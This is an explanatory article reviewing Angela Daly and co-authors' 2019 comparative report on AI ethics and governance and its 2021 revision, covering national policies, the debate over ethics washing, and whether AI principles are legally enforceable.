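# Angela Daly and co-authors, "Artificial Intelligence, Governance and Ethics: Global Perspectives" (2019)

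## The report, its authors and its two versions

*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* is a comparative report by the legal scholar Angela Daly, the technology ethicist Thilo Hagendorff and six colleagues, dated 28 June 2019. They describe how the European Union, China, India, the United States, Australia and several smaller jurisdictions were approaching the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), and ask whether anyone could enforce what governments and companies were publishing on the subject. In most cases nobody could, because almost none of the documents they considered were legally binding. In 2021 seven of the eight authors published a revised version as a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book.

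Much of the detail has aged, and the authors themselves gave the speed of events as their reason for publishing the report in the form it had. It remains useful mainly as a record of mid-2019, when governments and companies were issuing dozens of AI ethics statements but there was very little law specific to AI. Readers can use it as a baseline for judging what came afterwards.

### The wave of ethics principles

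In their ETH Zurich survey *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) counted 84 documents that set out principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of which appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, professional societies, non-profits, international bodies and others, including one federation of trade unions and one political party.

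The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its 23 Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, and Google published its own principles in June 2018. An expert group appointed by the European Commission finished its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles in May, and ministers from the G20 group of large economies agreed on theirs in June, the month Daly and her co-authors finished writing. Public worry prompted some of these documents. Jobin and colleagues mention fears about lost jobs, malicious use, biased systems and systems for which nobody is accountable. They also report a suspicion that companies were using such documents to avoid regulation.

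Ethics principles are published lists of values, such as fairness or transparency, that an organisation asks AI developers and users to follow. Anyone can endorse the Asilomar list, for example, without becoming legally bound to follow it.

Soft law is a wider term for principles, guidelines and standards that set expectations without direct government enforcement. One example is the set of AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, which then had 36 member states, most of them rich. Six non-members also endorsed the principles, and the G20 based its own non-binding text on them. Signing up raised expectations about a government's conduct but did not create a legal duty.

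Binding law, or hard law, means rules that a court or public authority can enforce. An example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, which includes an article on automated decisions about individuals.

These categories partly overlap. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a provisional report for the Council of Europe, treated the principles of companies and research institutions as soft law too. So "ethics principles" describes the content of a text, while "soft law" describes its legal standing. A text built around principles can even have legal force, as President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI did for federal agencies.

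### Daly and her co-authors

Daly studies how law applies to new digital technologies across borders. In June 2019 she worked at the Faculty of Law of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and was about to move to the University of Strathclyde in Scotland. A CUHK research grant for 2018–2019, titled "Governing the Future", supported the project.

Hagendorff worked at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Li Hui, a historian of science by training, was at the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science and regularly helped formulate Chinese government plans on AI. Monique Mann studied police technology and surveillance at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. Vidushi Marda, a lawyer in Bangalore, led work on AI and human rights for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Ben Wagner, in Vienna, worked on technology and human rights. The remaining two were in Hong Kong: Saskia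 Witteborn, a communication scholar specialising in migration, and Wei Wang, then a doctoral student in law.

This gave the report unusually good local knowledge, but it also meant that the profiles were written by people with positions in the debate. Li had contributed to the kind of policy that the China profile describes. Mann sat on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation, a campaigning body, and Wagner had already published an essay on ethics as an escape from regulation. None of this discredits the profiles. Several of the eight had studied or worked in the United States, but none held a post there in 2019, so they described American policy from outside.

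Some of the group had already been working on the theme. Digital Asia Hub (2018) listed Daly and Marda in the same session of a January 2019 conference, with Marda speaking on Indian AI policy and Daly on whether the debate about human rights and AI was taking an "ethical turn". CUHK then held a workshop on the global governance of AI and ethics on 20 and 21 June. Wang, in *Reflecting on Chinese Artificial Intelligence and National Responsible Innovation*, describes his co-authors as colleagues who had spoken there. The second day ended with a public seminar. CUHK Law's *CFRED's 7th LegalTech Seminar* (2019) announced Mann and Marda for it, alongside a member of Hong Kong's Legislative Council, the city's privacy commissioner and a researcher from the technology company Tencent. The report is dated one week after the seminar, and Daly and colleagues posted it on SSRN, a repository for working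 papers, with a posting date of 4 July.

### Expert description and systematic survey

The authors chose places they already knew and described each from public documents: national strategies, guidelines, parliamentary reports, legislation, company statements and some press coverage. They included texts that were presented as AI governance or AI ethics and, with a few exceptions, left out earlier initiatives on "big data" and connected devices. They did not set out a search procedure, a rule for when to stop looking or a coding scheme for comparing documents.

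Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the report has no contributions on Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Russia, and none on Indigenous approaches to AI or approaches informed by religious belief. They also cover only narrow AI, meaning applications designed for one particular task, and exclude general AI, which would handle many different tasks as a person can. Most AI in daily use in 2019 was narrow, but the restriction matters more now that general-purpose models are widely used.

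The ETH Zurich survey shows what a systematic method looked like at the same moment. Jobin and colleagues wrote a search protocol, tested it on a pilot and then worked through it in stages:

- Four web pages that collect links to AI guidelines gave them 27 usable documents once they had removed duplicates.
- Six keyword searches on Google, in a browser cleared of its history, added 28. They opened every link in the first 30 results and screened the rest up to the 200th.
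- Following references from one document to the next added 17.
- Watching for new releases until 23 April 2019 brought in the last 12.

One researcher then tagged the texts by hand, attaching 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those into eleven groups. The main result is a count of how many of the 84 documents mention each principle. Transparency appears in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. Another team could repeat the process and challenge each step.

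Hagendorff, one of Daly's co-authors, ran a second, smaller survey, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020). He searched six databases, discarded anything older than five years and kept documents that tried to cover AI ethics as a whole. He generally excluded documents that referred to a single country but made exceptions for the EU, the United States and China as the three AI "superpowers". That left 22 guidelines, one more than in his 2019 preprint, because he added a new report from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. He called the result semi-systematic and admitted a bias towards Western documents in English.

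Hagendorff's main product is a grid of guidelines against issues, in which privacy and fairness are each marked for 18 of the 22 documents. Grids like this make it easy to see what a whole literature repeats and what it leaves out, but they give each document one column, whatever its length. Microsoft's 75-word principles get the same space as a 108,092-word treatise from the engineering association IEEE.

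Neither survey could have produced the finding for which the Daly report is known. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), the version of their survey published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that September, Jobin and colleagues explain that they collected soft law and non-legal norms and excluded legal sources. A sample built that way cannot show how much of AI governance is binding. Daly and her co-authors could consider that question because they read the GDPR and the American executive order alongside the ethics documents. But they had no fixed set of documents, so their "almost all" is an informed judgement rather than a proportion of a known total.

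The choice of method made the biggest difference to the coverage of China. None of the 84 documents in the Zurich survey came from an issuer in China. The Zurich team took only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and three of the main Chinese texts came out in May and June 2019, after its search had closed. Daly's group, which had a member in Shanghai, covered all three within weeks.

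The two teams also disagree about India. Jobin and colleagues list the 2018 discussion paper on a national AI strategy from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, among their ethics guidelines. Daly and colleagues found that the same paper mentioned ethics without engaging meaningfully with fundamental rights or fairness, and reported that the Indian government had published no ethical framework. A coder looking for ethical statements will find some in the paper, but a reader may well conclude that they don't amount to a framework. That conclusion seems more useful for understanding Indian policy, though it depends on trusting the reader's judgment.

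None of the three works measured whether guidelines change what people do. Hagendorff answered "No, most often not", but he says that he approached implementation from a theoretical perspective, and his grid has no data on conduct. His work is also not independent support for the Daly report, which cites it on several points.

### From the 2019 report to the 2021 chapter

The revised version is shorter on places and sharper on law.

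| | 2019 report | 2021 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Eight | Seven, without Witteborn |
| Form | Working paper | Peer-reviewed book chapter |
| Places with their own profile | EU, Council of Europe, Germany, Austria, UK, India, China, Hong Kong, US, Australia | Australia, China, EU (including Germany), India, US |
| Initiatives covered | Government, corporate, technical and non-profit | Mainly government |
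| Legal enforceability | Part of one of seven closing reflections | The central question |
| Position described | June 2019 | Mid-2020 |

Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues say that *AI, Governance and Ethics* looks at "one particular aspect", the extent to which government initiatives are legally enforceable. This version omits Austria, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, as well as the separate account of the Council of Europe. It reduces the coverage of international bodies to a passage in the opening pages and gives companies a few lines in the Chinese and American profiles. It also drops the closing questions about who gets to take part in writing ethics principles. It adds a year of new policy and a warning that legal force does not by itself stop unethical uses of AI.

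The new emphasis suits the book, *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, edited by Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021). It covers what data mining and algorithmic analysis mean for constitutional law, and the legal scholars and practitioners it is meant for will want to know what the state can enforce.

The most interesting cut from the 2019 report to the chapter is a short theory of how AI ethics can work in practice. On this view, ethicists should stay close to the engineers and companies they hope to influence and avoid laying down universal rules of right and wrong, because people who feel a constraint as external tend to react by doing what it forbids. In the same report, the authors worry that ethics documents without binding force are window dressing. Both can be true if ethics is used for advice and law for binding rules, but the authors never made that argument.

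The revised chapter is less explicit about its limits than the original report. Daly and colleagues still say that their coverage is not exhaustive, but they no longer list the missing regions or specify that by AI they mean narrow AI.

Library records also differ on the date. Cambridge gives 1 November 2021 for online publication. The University of Dundee gives 1 November 2022, which looks like an error in the year, since Deakin University posted its own copy on 1 January 2022. The Dundee entry also reproduces the abstract of the 2019 report, which describes material on private companies such as Microsoft, though the authors had removed most of that material from the later version.

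The date of the research matters more to anyone using the chapter as evidence. The authors consulted most of their online sources in June 2020 and the last of them on 13 August 2020, more than fourteen months before publication. The chapter still describes the European Commission's next step on AI regulation as due in late 2020.

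## What the authors found in each country and region

Europe takes up the most pages of the 2019 report. It is also the clearest example of what the authors meant by legal force, because the EU had both a binding data protection law and voluntary ethics guidelines.

### The European Union and Germany

The GDPR was the binding law. Article 21 gives people a right to object to certain uses of their data, Article 22 covers automated decisions about individuals, and Article 3 extends the regulation to some organisations outside the EU. Daly and colleagues note that scholars disagreed about what these articles require in practice and whether they go far enough.

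The EU's texts on AI itself had no legal force in June 2019. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics in February 2017, asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation. More than two years later the Commission had not done so. It had published a communication in 2018 promising an "appropriate ethical and legal framework". (The authors date this to March, but Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, gives April.)

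The best-known European document came from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people from universities, industry and civil society who advised the Commission. In their April 2019 guidelines they set seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI, which the European Commission, in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), explains roughly as follows:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and keep control
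- technical robustness and safety, with a fallback plan
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, with audits and a means of redress

The group added a checklist for putting the requirements into practice, and organisations tested it between June and December 2019. The checklist was voluntary, and companies faced no legal consequences for ignoring the guidelines.

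The guidelines became controversial because the group removed the term "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out completely. For *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta interviewed members about the drafting. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were originally assigned to define the red lines. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members pushed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

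Much of this account comes from people who lost the argument. A consumer representative on the group blamed the trade association Digitaleurope, whose head declined to comment. But Metzinger (2019) had already told a European Parliament seminar in March, before the guidelines were published, that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The group's membership also makes the account plausible. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives, including lobbyists, and four experts in ethics. Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", although he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

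The same group returned to the language of red lines in June 2019, when it issued 33 policy and investment recommendations. It called for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals and asked governments to commit not to engage in mass surveillance. Daly and colleagues thought this might answer some of the criticism, but they still considered the earlier omission significant and doubted whether EU institutions would follow the advice. Others objected to the recommendations themselves. The digital rights organisation Access Now, in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, welcomed the proposed ban but complained that the group's overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as possible. Veale argued that the group had failed to acknowledge key issues of power and infrastructure in the digital economy.

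By mid-2020 the Commission was preparing to legislate. Its White Paper of February 2020 proposed extra legal requirements for "high-risk" applications, meaning those where both the sector and the particular use involved significant risks. Healthcare might be a high-risk sector, for example, but a flaw in a hospital's appointment system would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation. Developers of high-risk systems would face rules on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, with specific requirements for remote biometric identification. These proposals were published for consultation and were not yet binding.

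Germany published its own AI strategy in 2018, with €3 billion of planned spending and the aim of making "AI Made in Germany" a recognised mark of quality. The 2019 report describes the spending as justified almost entirely by international competition. The 2021 chapter adds the work of the Data Ethics Commission, whose 16 experts produced 75 "rules", which were recommendations to the federal government, for implementing principles such as human dignity, privacy and solidarity. A separate group of experts then described in detail how organisations could put ethical principles into practice, and Germany's national platform for AI proposed a certification scheme with labels for consumers. The authors treat this as the most practical work in their sample and compare Australia's guidance unfavourably with it.

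### Austria and the United Kingdom

Austria had held meetings with hundreds of stakeholders and was still drafting its AI strategy when a political scandal brought down its government in 2019. Daly and colleagues say members of that government had openly shown interest in pooling citizens' data and selling it to the highest bidder to attract research, which they note would clearly conflict with the GDPR. They cite no source for the claim, so readers have to rely on the authors' local knowledge.

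The British government wanted to "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data" and set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had produced nothing substantive by June 2019. A House of Lords committee had suggested five non-binding principles and saw no need yet for AI-specific regulation. The authors doubted that Britain could lead on ethics after Brexit while the EU was moving faster.

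### China

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI. One interim goal was to have new laws, regulations and ethical norms for AI by 2025. China therefore planned ethics and law together from the start, but as of June 2019 the published results were all principles and pledges.

The Beijing AI Principles, which Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent supported, covered unemployment, international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", and long-term risks from artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The EU expert group had just cut its section on long-term risks to a footnote after two members threatened to resign over the section. An industry alliance under a Chinese ministry also drafted a self-discipline pledge.

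In June 2019 an expert group set up by China's Ministry of Science and Technology released eight principles for AI governance. Daly and colleagues single out "agile governance", the idea that authorities should deal with problems from AI as soon as they arise. Legislation can take so long in China that the technology may have changed before a law passes. The EU's experts also used the term "agile" for policy-making, but they meant regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The authors conclude that the Chinese principles, like those elsewhere, are not legally enforceable.

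A year later they described the first moves towards law. National and local authorities had introduced or were testing rules for drones, self-driving cars and automated financial advice. The internet regulator had drafted a rule requiring platforms to label news and posts synthesised by AI. Two courts had reached opposite conclusions on whether an AI system could count as the creator of a work under copyright law. Daly and colleagues present this as ethics turning into law, but they don't trace any of the rules back to a particular principle, and governments might well have regulated drones and self-driving cars without any ethics documents.

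Hong Kong has its own legal system. By 2019, its privacy commissioner had recommended three values to companies handling data, after consulting industry: "respectful, beneficial and fair".

### The United States

On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed the only AI governance document that the authors classed as having legal force. Trump (2019), in *Executive Order 13859*, set five principles for federal policy:

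- pursue technological breakthroughs
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to testing and deployment
- train workers
- build public trust and protect "civil liberties, privacy, and American values"
- open foreign markets to American AI and keep critical technology away from rivals

The order is mostly an industrial strategy. Only its item on public trust resembles the ethics principles published elsewhere. The order also gave agencies six objectives, including more investment in research, better access to federal data and fewer barriers to the use of AI.

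The order's legal force was also narrow. It instructed federal agencies, and under its final section it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a person harmed by an AI system could not rely on it. Even the agencies' deadlines were not firm in practice. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and regulation, 180 days, until August 2019, to issue guidance on regulating AI. OMB announced a draft the following January in its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020).

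OMB's acting director, Vought (2020), issued the draft as *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. He set ten principles for agencies to consider, including public participation, fairness, disclosure and safety. He also told agencies to avoid needlessly hampering innovation, to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to consider alternatives such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards. The draft did not cover the government's own use of AI.

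Daly and colleagues quote the instruction in Vought's draft that agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach", but they omit the rest of the sentence. Vought ruled out only a precautionary approach that holds AI to "such an impossibly high standard that society cannot enjoy their benefits", which is a much weaker instruction. The authors are still right that the draft leans towards deregulation, since it requires agencies to have a reason to regulate. They also observe that the Food and Drug Administration was proposing frameworks for AI in medical devices at the time, perhaps avoiding this obstacle by presenting them as clarifications of existing rules.

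Before 2019, most American activity on AI ethics had come from companies and non-profits. These efforts could be fragile. Google announced an ethics committee in 2019 and disbanded it soon afterwards, following objections to one member. The strictest measure in the 2019 profile was San Francisco's ban that May on the use of facial recognition by its own agencies and police, mainly over inaccuracy and racial discrimination. The 2021 chapter omits the ban, which is odd because it was binding law on a specific use of AI, although that version concentrates on national policy.

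### India

India had plans for using AI but no government principles for governing it. A task force report named ten sectors for deployment, including national security and agriculture, and the 2018 strategy paper described India as a "garage" for AI applications. Daly and colleagues report that the private sector heavily influenced both documents and that academics and civil society were rarely, if ever, invited to contribute. India had no data protection law, and a pending bill dealt poorly with inferred data, meaning what a system works out about people from other information.

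In India, the authors found that facial recognition was being deployed faster than it was being regulated. In July 2019 the Home Ministry announced a nationwide facial recognition system that would draw on CCTV footage, newspapers and pictures from police raids. That December, during protests over changes to citizenship law, Delhi police reportedly used facial recognition to identify "habitual protestors" and "rowdy elements". In early 2020 the home minister said the technology had identified more than a thousand rioters.

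India did have relevant law, though. In 2017 its Supreme Court ruled that the state may infringe privacy only for a legitimate aim, and only by means that are necessary, proportionate and rationally connected to that aim. Daly and colleagues say without qualification that the national system violates this test, but they cite only a magazine article by Marda, one of the chapter's authors, and no court decision on the system. Her argument is credible because the government had announced the system without any legal basis. If she is right, part of the problem in India was that nobody was enforcing an existing constitutional rule. The draft data protection bill might not have solved that, because it contained large exceptions for the state.

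### Australia

According to the authors, Australia was the only Western democracy without comprehensive, enforceable human rights protection. In 2019 its government was consulting on a discussion paper that proposed eight draft ethics principles and a "toolkit" of measures such as impact assessments. The authors criticise the paper for relying on foreign case studies, and they report a complaint from Australian privacy experts that its drafters had misunderstood the country's privacy law.

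After the consultation, the government merged two draft principles and added a new one. The final eight cover human, social and environmental wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, safe and reliable operation, transparency, accountability, and people's ability to challenge what an AI system does. Regulatory and legal compliance is no longer a separate principle, as it was in the draft. Daly and colleagues had called it odd to list obeying the law as an ethical principle, since people ought to do so anyway and the law may be unethical.

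The final principles are voluntary, but the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed laws requiring that people be told when AI is in use and that AI-informed decisions be explainable. It also called for a moratorium on facial recognition until a suitable legal framework existed. None of these proposals had become law by mid-2020.

### How the jurisdictions compare

| Jurisdiction | Main documents | Legal force, June 2019 | Legal force, mid-2020 |
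|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Expert group's guidelines (2019); White Paper (2020) | None, but GDPR applies | None yet; binding rules proposed for high-risk uses |
| Germany | AI strategy (2018); Data Ethics Commission's 75 rules (2019) | None | None |
| China | Development plan (2017); eight governance principles (2019) | None | Principles not binding; some sector rules introduced or on trial |
| United States | Executive order (2019); draft guidance (2020) | Order binds federal agencies | Same; guidance still a draft |
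| India | National strategy paper (2018) | None | None; data protection bill pending |
| Australia | Eight ethics principles | Draft | Voluntary |
| UK | Lords committee's five principles (2018) | None | Not covered |
| Austria | Strategy in preparation | None | Not covered |

The authors rank the EU and China as the most advanced of the four large jurisdictions. They place the United States behind them but catching up by 2020, and India as the outlier. They give no scoring method, but the ranking seems to follow how much each government had published, because the United States comes third despite having the only order with legal force. The ranking is a fair measure of official attention to AI ethics but a poor measure of how well each place protected people.

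India remained the outlier in 2020 even though it had joined the Global Partnership on AI, a new group of governments committed to responsible AI. The partnership also shows the mix of rivalry and cooperation that the authors found everywhere. Its founders included the EU, the United States and Australia, but not China or Russia. Trump's order was meant to keep America's lead, China aimed to be the global leader by 2030, and the European Commission promised to "strive to export its values across the world", but all three also called for international collaboration. The authors had reason to doubt that this would lead to binding international rules, because the United States, Russia and other countries had blocked formal negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2018.

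Daly and colleagues suggest that smaller countries tend to adopt principles written by larger ones. Their example, Australia, fits this pattern. Germany fits less well, because they also count it among the smaller players but suggest that German certification proposals might be forerunners of EU law. Membership of a large bloc may therefore matter more than size.

In 2019 the authors raised the possibility that small countries might take on less ethical projects to attract investment, as Austria's data pool implied. This relates to their concern about jurisdiction shopping, where researchers or companies move work to places with laxer standards. The 2021 chapter slightly overstates the gap when it calls the problem "largely or completely unaddressed" in current initiatives, because an EU advisory group on ethics had warned about "ethics shopping" in March 2018, in a statement that the 2019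 report discusses. But the group only gave a warning, and the closest thing to a remedy in any of the profiles is the GDPR's reach beyond the EU.

The same principles appeared across jurisdictions, especially transparency, explainability and accountability. The authors cite Hagendorff's explanation that these principles are often the easiest to express mathematically, so engineers can work with them. Privacy was also common, even in the United States, which lacked robust privacy law. The authors add that people may use the same words with different cultural, legal and philosophical understandings. This is probably true, but they leave it for future work and don't compare what any one principle meant in two countries.

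### What the documents left out and who wrote them

Daly and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the lists of principles left out the hidden resources AI depends on, such as energy, raw materials and human labour, and the wider social setting in which people use it. They also asked whether the documents questioned using AI at all or took its use for granted.

The criticism about environmental costs needs some qualification. The authors credit the EU expert group's June recommendations with raising sustainability, but environmental well-being was already one of the seven requirements in April, and it later appeared in Australia's final list. Still, naming the environment is much less than measuring the energy a system uses. The criticism about whether to use AI at all is stronger. The red lines were an attempt to answer that question for particular uses, but they were dropped from the guidelines.

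Many ethics documents also paid little attention to existing law. Data protection, intellectual property, fundamental rights and administrative law all apply to AI even if an ethics document doesn't mention them. By 2020 the authors saw more governments acknowledging this, but still worried that newcomers to AI would assume their work was unregulated. Research on other new technologies had suggested that some newcomers assume this.

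In their last set of questions in 2019, the authors asked who wrote the principles, who paid for the work, and whether the people involved resembled the wider population. They did not investigate this systematically, but the profiles contain partial answers. Industry held half the seats in the EU expert group and had a strong influence on policy in India. Participants in the Asilomar principles came mainly from universities and industry. The authors could not tell whether Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had consulted anyone outside industry. Austria had involved hundreds of stakeholders, though the authors thought it had not always chosen them or run the meetings well.

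## Four views on ethics principles and binding law, and how the report was used

Companies took part in these drafting groups, which added to suspicions that they wanted ethics principles instead of regulation. Defenders of voluntary principles replied that law would take longer and that principles could help prepare for it. Daly and some of her co-authors later also questioned whether binding law would be enough and whether lists of principles were a good approach at all.

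### Principles as a substitute for regulation

Ben Wagner, one of the 2019 report's eight authors, had made this case a year earlier in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), arguing that companies and governments were treating ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. He described a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI company, kept emphasising how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that.

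Wagner also criticised the European Commission's plan to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission didn't simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. Putting them into voluntary guidelines turned them into what he called "potential fundamental rights". Nobody could go to court over a breach of the guidelines, and the Commission would probably legislate only after frequent and well-publicised violations. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, and either guidelines or legislation could reach companies that it does not bind directly.

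He did not want to abandon ethics, and he proposed six minimum criteria for a serious initiative:

- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake in the technology
- independent oversight from outside
- openness about why the organisation took its decisions
- a stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing them
- no use of ethics to replace fundamental or human rights
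- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and what happens if the two conflict

An organisation could meet all six without any new legislation. Wagner objected to using ethics in place of legal rights, which he thought damaged ethics itself.

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher on the EU expert group, went further and accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant taking part in ethical debates to postpone or prevent legislation. In April 2019, Times Higher Education reported his warning to university leaders that big technology firms were funding academic research to create an illusion of action. In his op-ed that month, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpted, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that robust AI would just make an untrustworthy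 company more effective at behaving badly. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment, having worked with him on passages that the group left out.

Some evidence suggests that the guidelines delayed work on law. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. The interruption suited the trade association Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the tight timetable is enough to explain it, and the episode does not show that anyone planned the delay. The delay lasted some months, and the group issued its policy recommendations in June 2019.

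In the closing part of the 2019 report, Daly and colleagues use "ethics washing" more broadly, for any non-binding initiative that serves as window dressing while governments and companies continue unethical uses of AI. An initiative can fit this description even if nobody intends it to delay binding law. Their evidence is that several of the places they studied had both ethics guidelines and AI applications that might fail those guidelines. So the guidelines had not fully worked, but we can't tell from this whether conduct would have been worse without them, or whether law would have arrived sooner.

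ARTICLE 19, the free-expression group where Daly's co-author Vidushi Marda worked, proposed human rights law as the remedy. Its *Governance with teeth* came out in April 2019, two months before the joint report. The group complained that ethics initiatives rarely had independent oversight or consequences for failure. Google, for example, published its AI principles after employees objected to Project Maven, a US military project to improve drone targeting, but did not disclose how far the principles affected its work. The group also cited a study in which researchers told software engineers to consider a professional code of ethics and observed no effect on what they did.

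Human rights law identifies who holds a right and who owes a duty, offers remedies, and draws on long experience of weighing one right against another. It is weaker on companies, because ARTICLE 19 relies heavily on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights for their duties, and these, like ethics principles, are not legally binding. ARTICLE 19 also accepts that human rights are only a minimum and that ethical principles can set goals beyond them.

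Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, makes a more recent version of the case for law. He argues that ethical values correspond only loosely to legal rights, that ethical theories conflict, and that nobody can enforce ethics. He adds that ethics has no authority that can settle a dispute and no agreed procedure for weighing values. For example, techniques that protect privacy in machine learning can make a model less fair to some groups. Courts can weigh such conflicts with a proportionality test, like the one India's Supreme Court set for privacy. The most persuasive of his five points is the one about settling disputes, because a company that dislikes an ethics committee's decision can ignore it or set up a different committee.

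### Principles as a first step towards law

Anna Jobin, first author of the ETH Zurich survey, made the main argument for voluntary principles to the technology news site Tech Monitor in 2021. She said soft law comes first with new technologies because it is much faster. Different groups can draw it up as needed, apply it across industries and borders, and implement it flexibly.

Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 soft law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019. About 90% dated from 2017 or later. The researchers included standards and best practices as well as principles, which helps explain why they found so many more than the 84 documents in the Zurich survey. Public bodies created more than a third of the programmes.

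About 70% of the programmes did not publicly disclose any enforcement mechanism. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a member of the team, told Tech Monitor that organisations would certainly abandon a programme if they found that enforcing it was not in their interest. Some organisations may enforce their commitments without publishing how, and the mechanisms in the other 30%, roughly 190 programmes, may work badly. The 70% figure is good evidence that outsiders usually can't check whether anyone follows these commitments, but weaker evidence that nobody follows them.

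Larsson (2020), in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, described principles as a first stage, in which people can agree on values quickly, followed by a second stage of procedures, standards and legislation. He accepted that companies used self-regulation as an argument against law, but thought guidelines might be popular just as much because AI was developing quickly and lawmakers did not yet have the research they needed to write good rules. He also thought the EU expert group's guidelines had clearly influenced the Commission's White Paper. More than 350 organisations had tested the group's checklist before it issued a final version in July 2020.

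The example of Germany's Data Ethics Commission supports this view. In April 2019 Klöver and Fanta mentioned it as a possible case of ethics replacing regulation, but it later recommended regulating AI by level of risk, in a way Larsson considered more nuanced than the White Paper's. Two ethicists from the EU group criticised the White Paper in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, complaining that the European Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

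Larsson suggested a way to tell the two views apart. If guidelines were popular because AI was developing quickly, procedures and law should follow as the next stage. If industry meant them as a toothless substitute, it would strongly resist that stage. The test is useful, but the order of events alone can't settle which view is right, because public worry about AI might have produced both the principles and the later laws.

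The introduction to the 2019 report contains another argument for modest principles, which is hard to reconcile with the report's own conclusion and was later cut from the 2021 chapter. Daly and colleagues argue that ethicists should stay close to the people who develop AI and avoid laying down universal rules. They admit that this closeness forces ethicists to be narrow and pragmatic, but they think radical demands made from a distance will have hardly any effect. They prefer "irritation", which means pointing out blind spots, to "orientation", which means telling people firmly what to do, because they expect strong demands to backfire.

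The drafting of the EU guidelines doesn't fit this theory well. Industry held half the seats, so the ethicists were certainly close to the companies, and the group removed the red lines, which were strong demands. According to the introduction, this should have made the guidelines more effective, but the report later uses the episode as its leading example of ethics washing. The report also cites no research for the claim that strong demands backfire. Laws are strong demands and most people obey most of them, so the claim can't be true in general, though it may be true of demands from ethicists with no authority over the people they address.

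Without this theory, the 2021 chapter makes a more consistent case for law but no longer explains how ethicists might change what engineers do.

### Law washing

By 2021 the authors had also become more doubtful about legal force itself. Their argument rests on President Trump's 2019 executive order and runs roughly as follows:

1. The order had legal force, unlike almost all the other AI governance documents they examined.
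2. The order and the guidance that followed from it directed federal agencies to refrain from regulating AI unless regulation was necessary.
3. A binding document can therefore make protective rules less likely.
4. Legal force does not guarantee better results, so people should judge both the form of a rule (whether it binds anyone) and its substance (what it requires).

Daly and colleagues use the term "law washing", by analogy with ethics washing, for the danger that a legally binding rule can still fail to stop unethical uses of AI.

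One example is enough to support this conclusion, because Daly and her co-authors claim only that legal force does not necessarily lead to better results. But the example is weaker than it looks, because the order told agencies to reduce barriers to the use of AI, while the explicit instruction to avoid unnecessary rules was in draft guidance that was not yet binding in mid-2020. The authors also don't identify an unethical use of AI that continued because of the order.

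The term covers two problems with different solutions. If a binding rule requires too little, as in the American case, the government needs a better rule. It needs a stronger regulator or more willing courts if a good rule exists but nobody enforces it. India's national facial recognition system may be an example of the second problem, though Daly and her co-authors don't make that connection.

Moraes gives another example of the second problem. Websites use cookie banners to comply with data protection law, but researchers have found designs that mislead people into accepting more cookies than they realise. This is closer to "washing" in the ordinary sense, because the banner makes the company look compliant. Daly and colleagues don't name anyone who used the executive order's legal status to make American AI look ethical.

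They add that law can fail because companies don't turn it into engineering practice, or because doing so is impractical, so they welcome guidance that governments develop with researchers and industry. This is a partial return to the close relationship with industry they recommended in 2019, but its purpose is now to make binding rules work.

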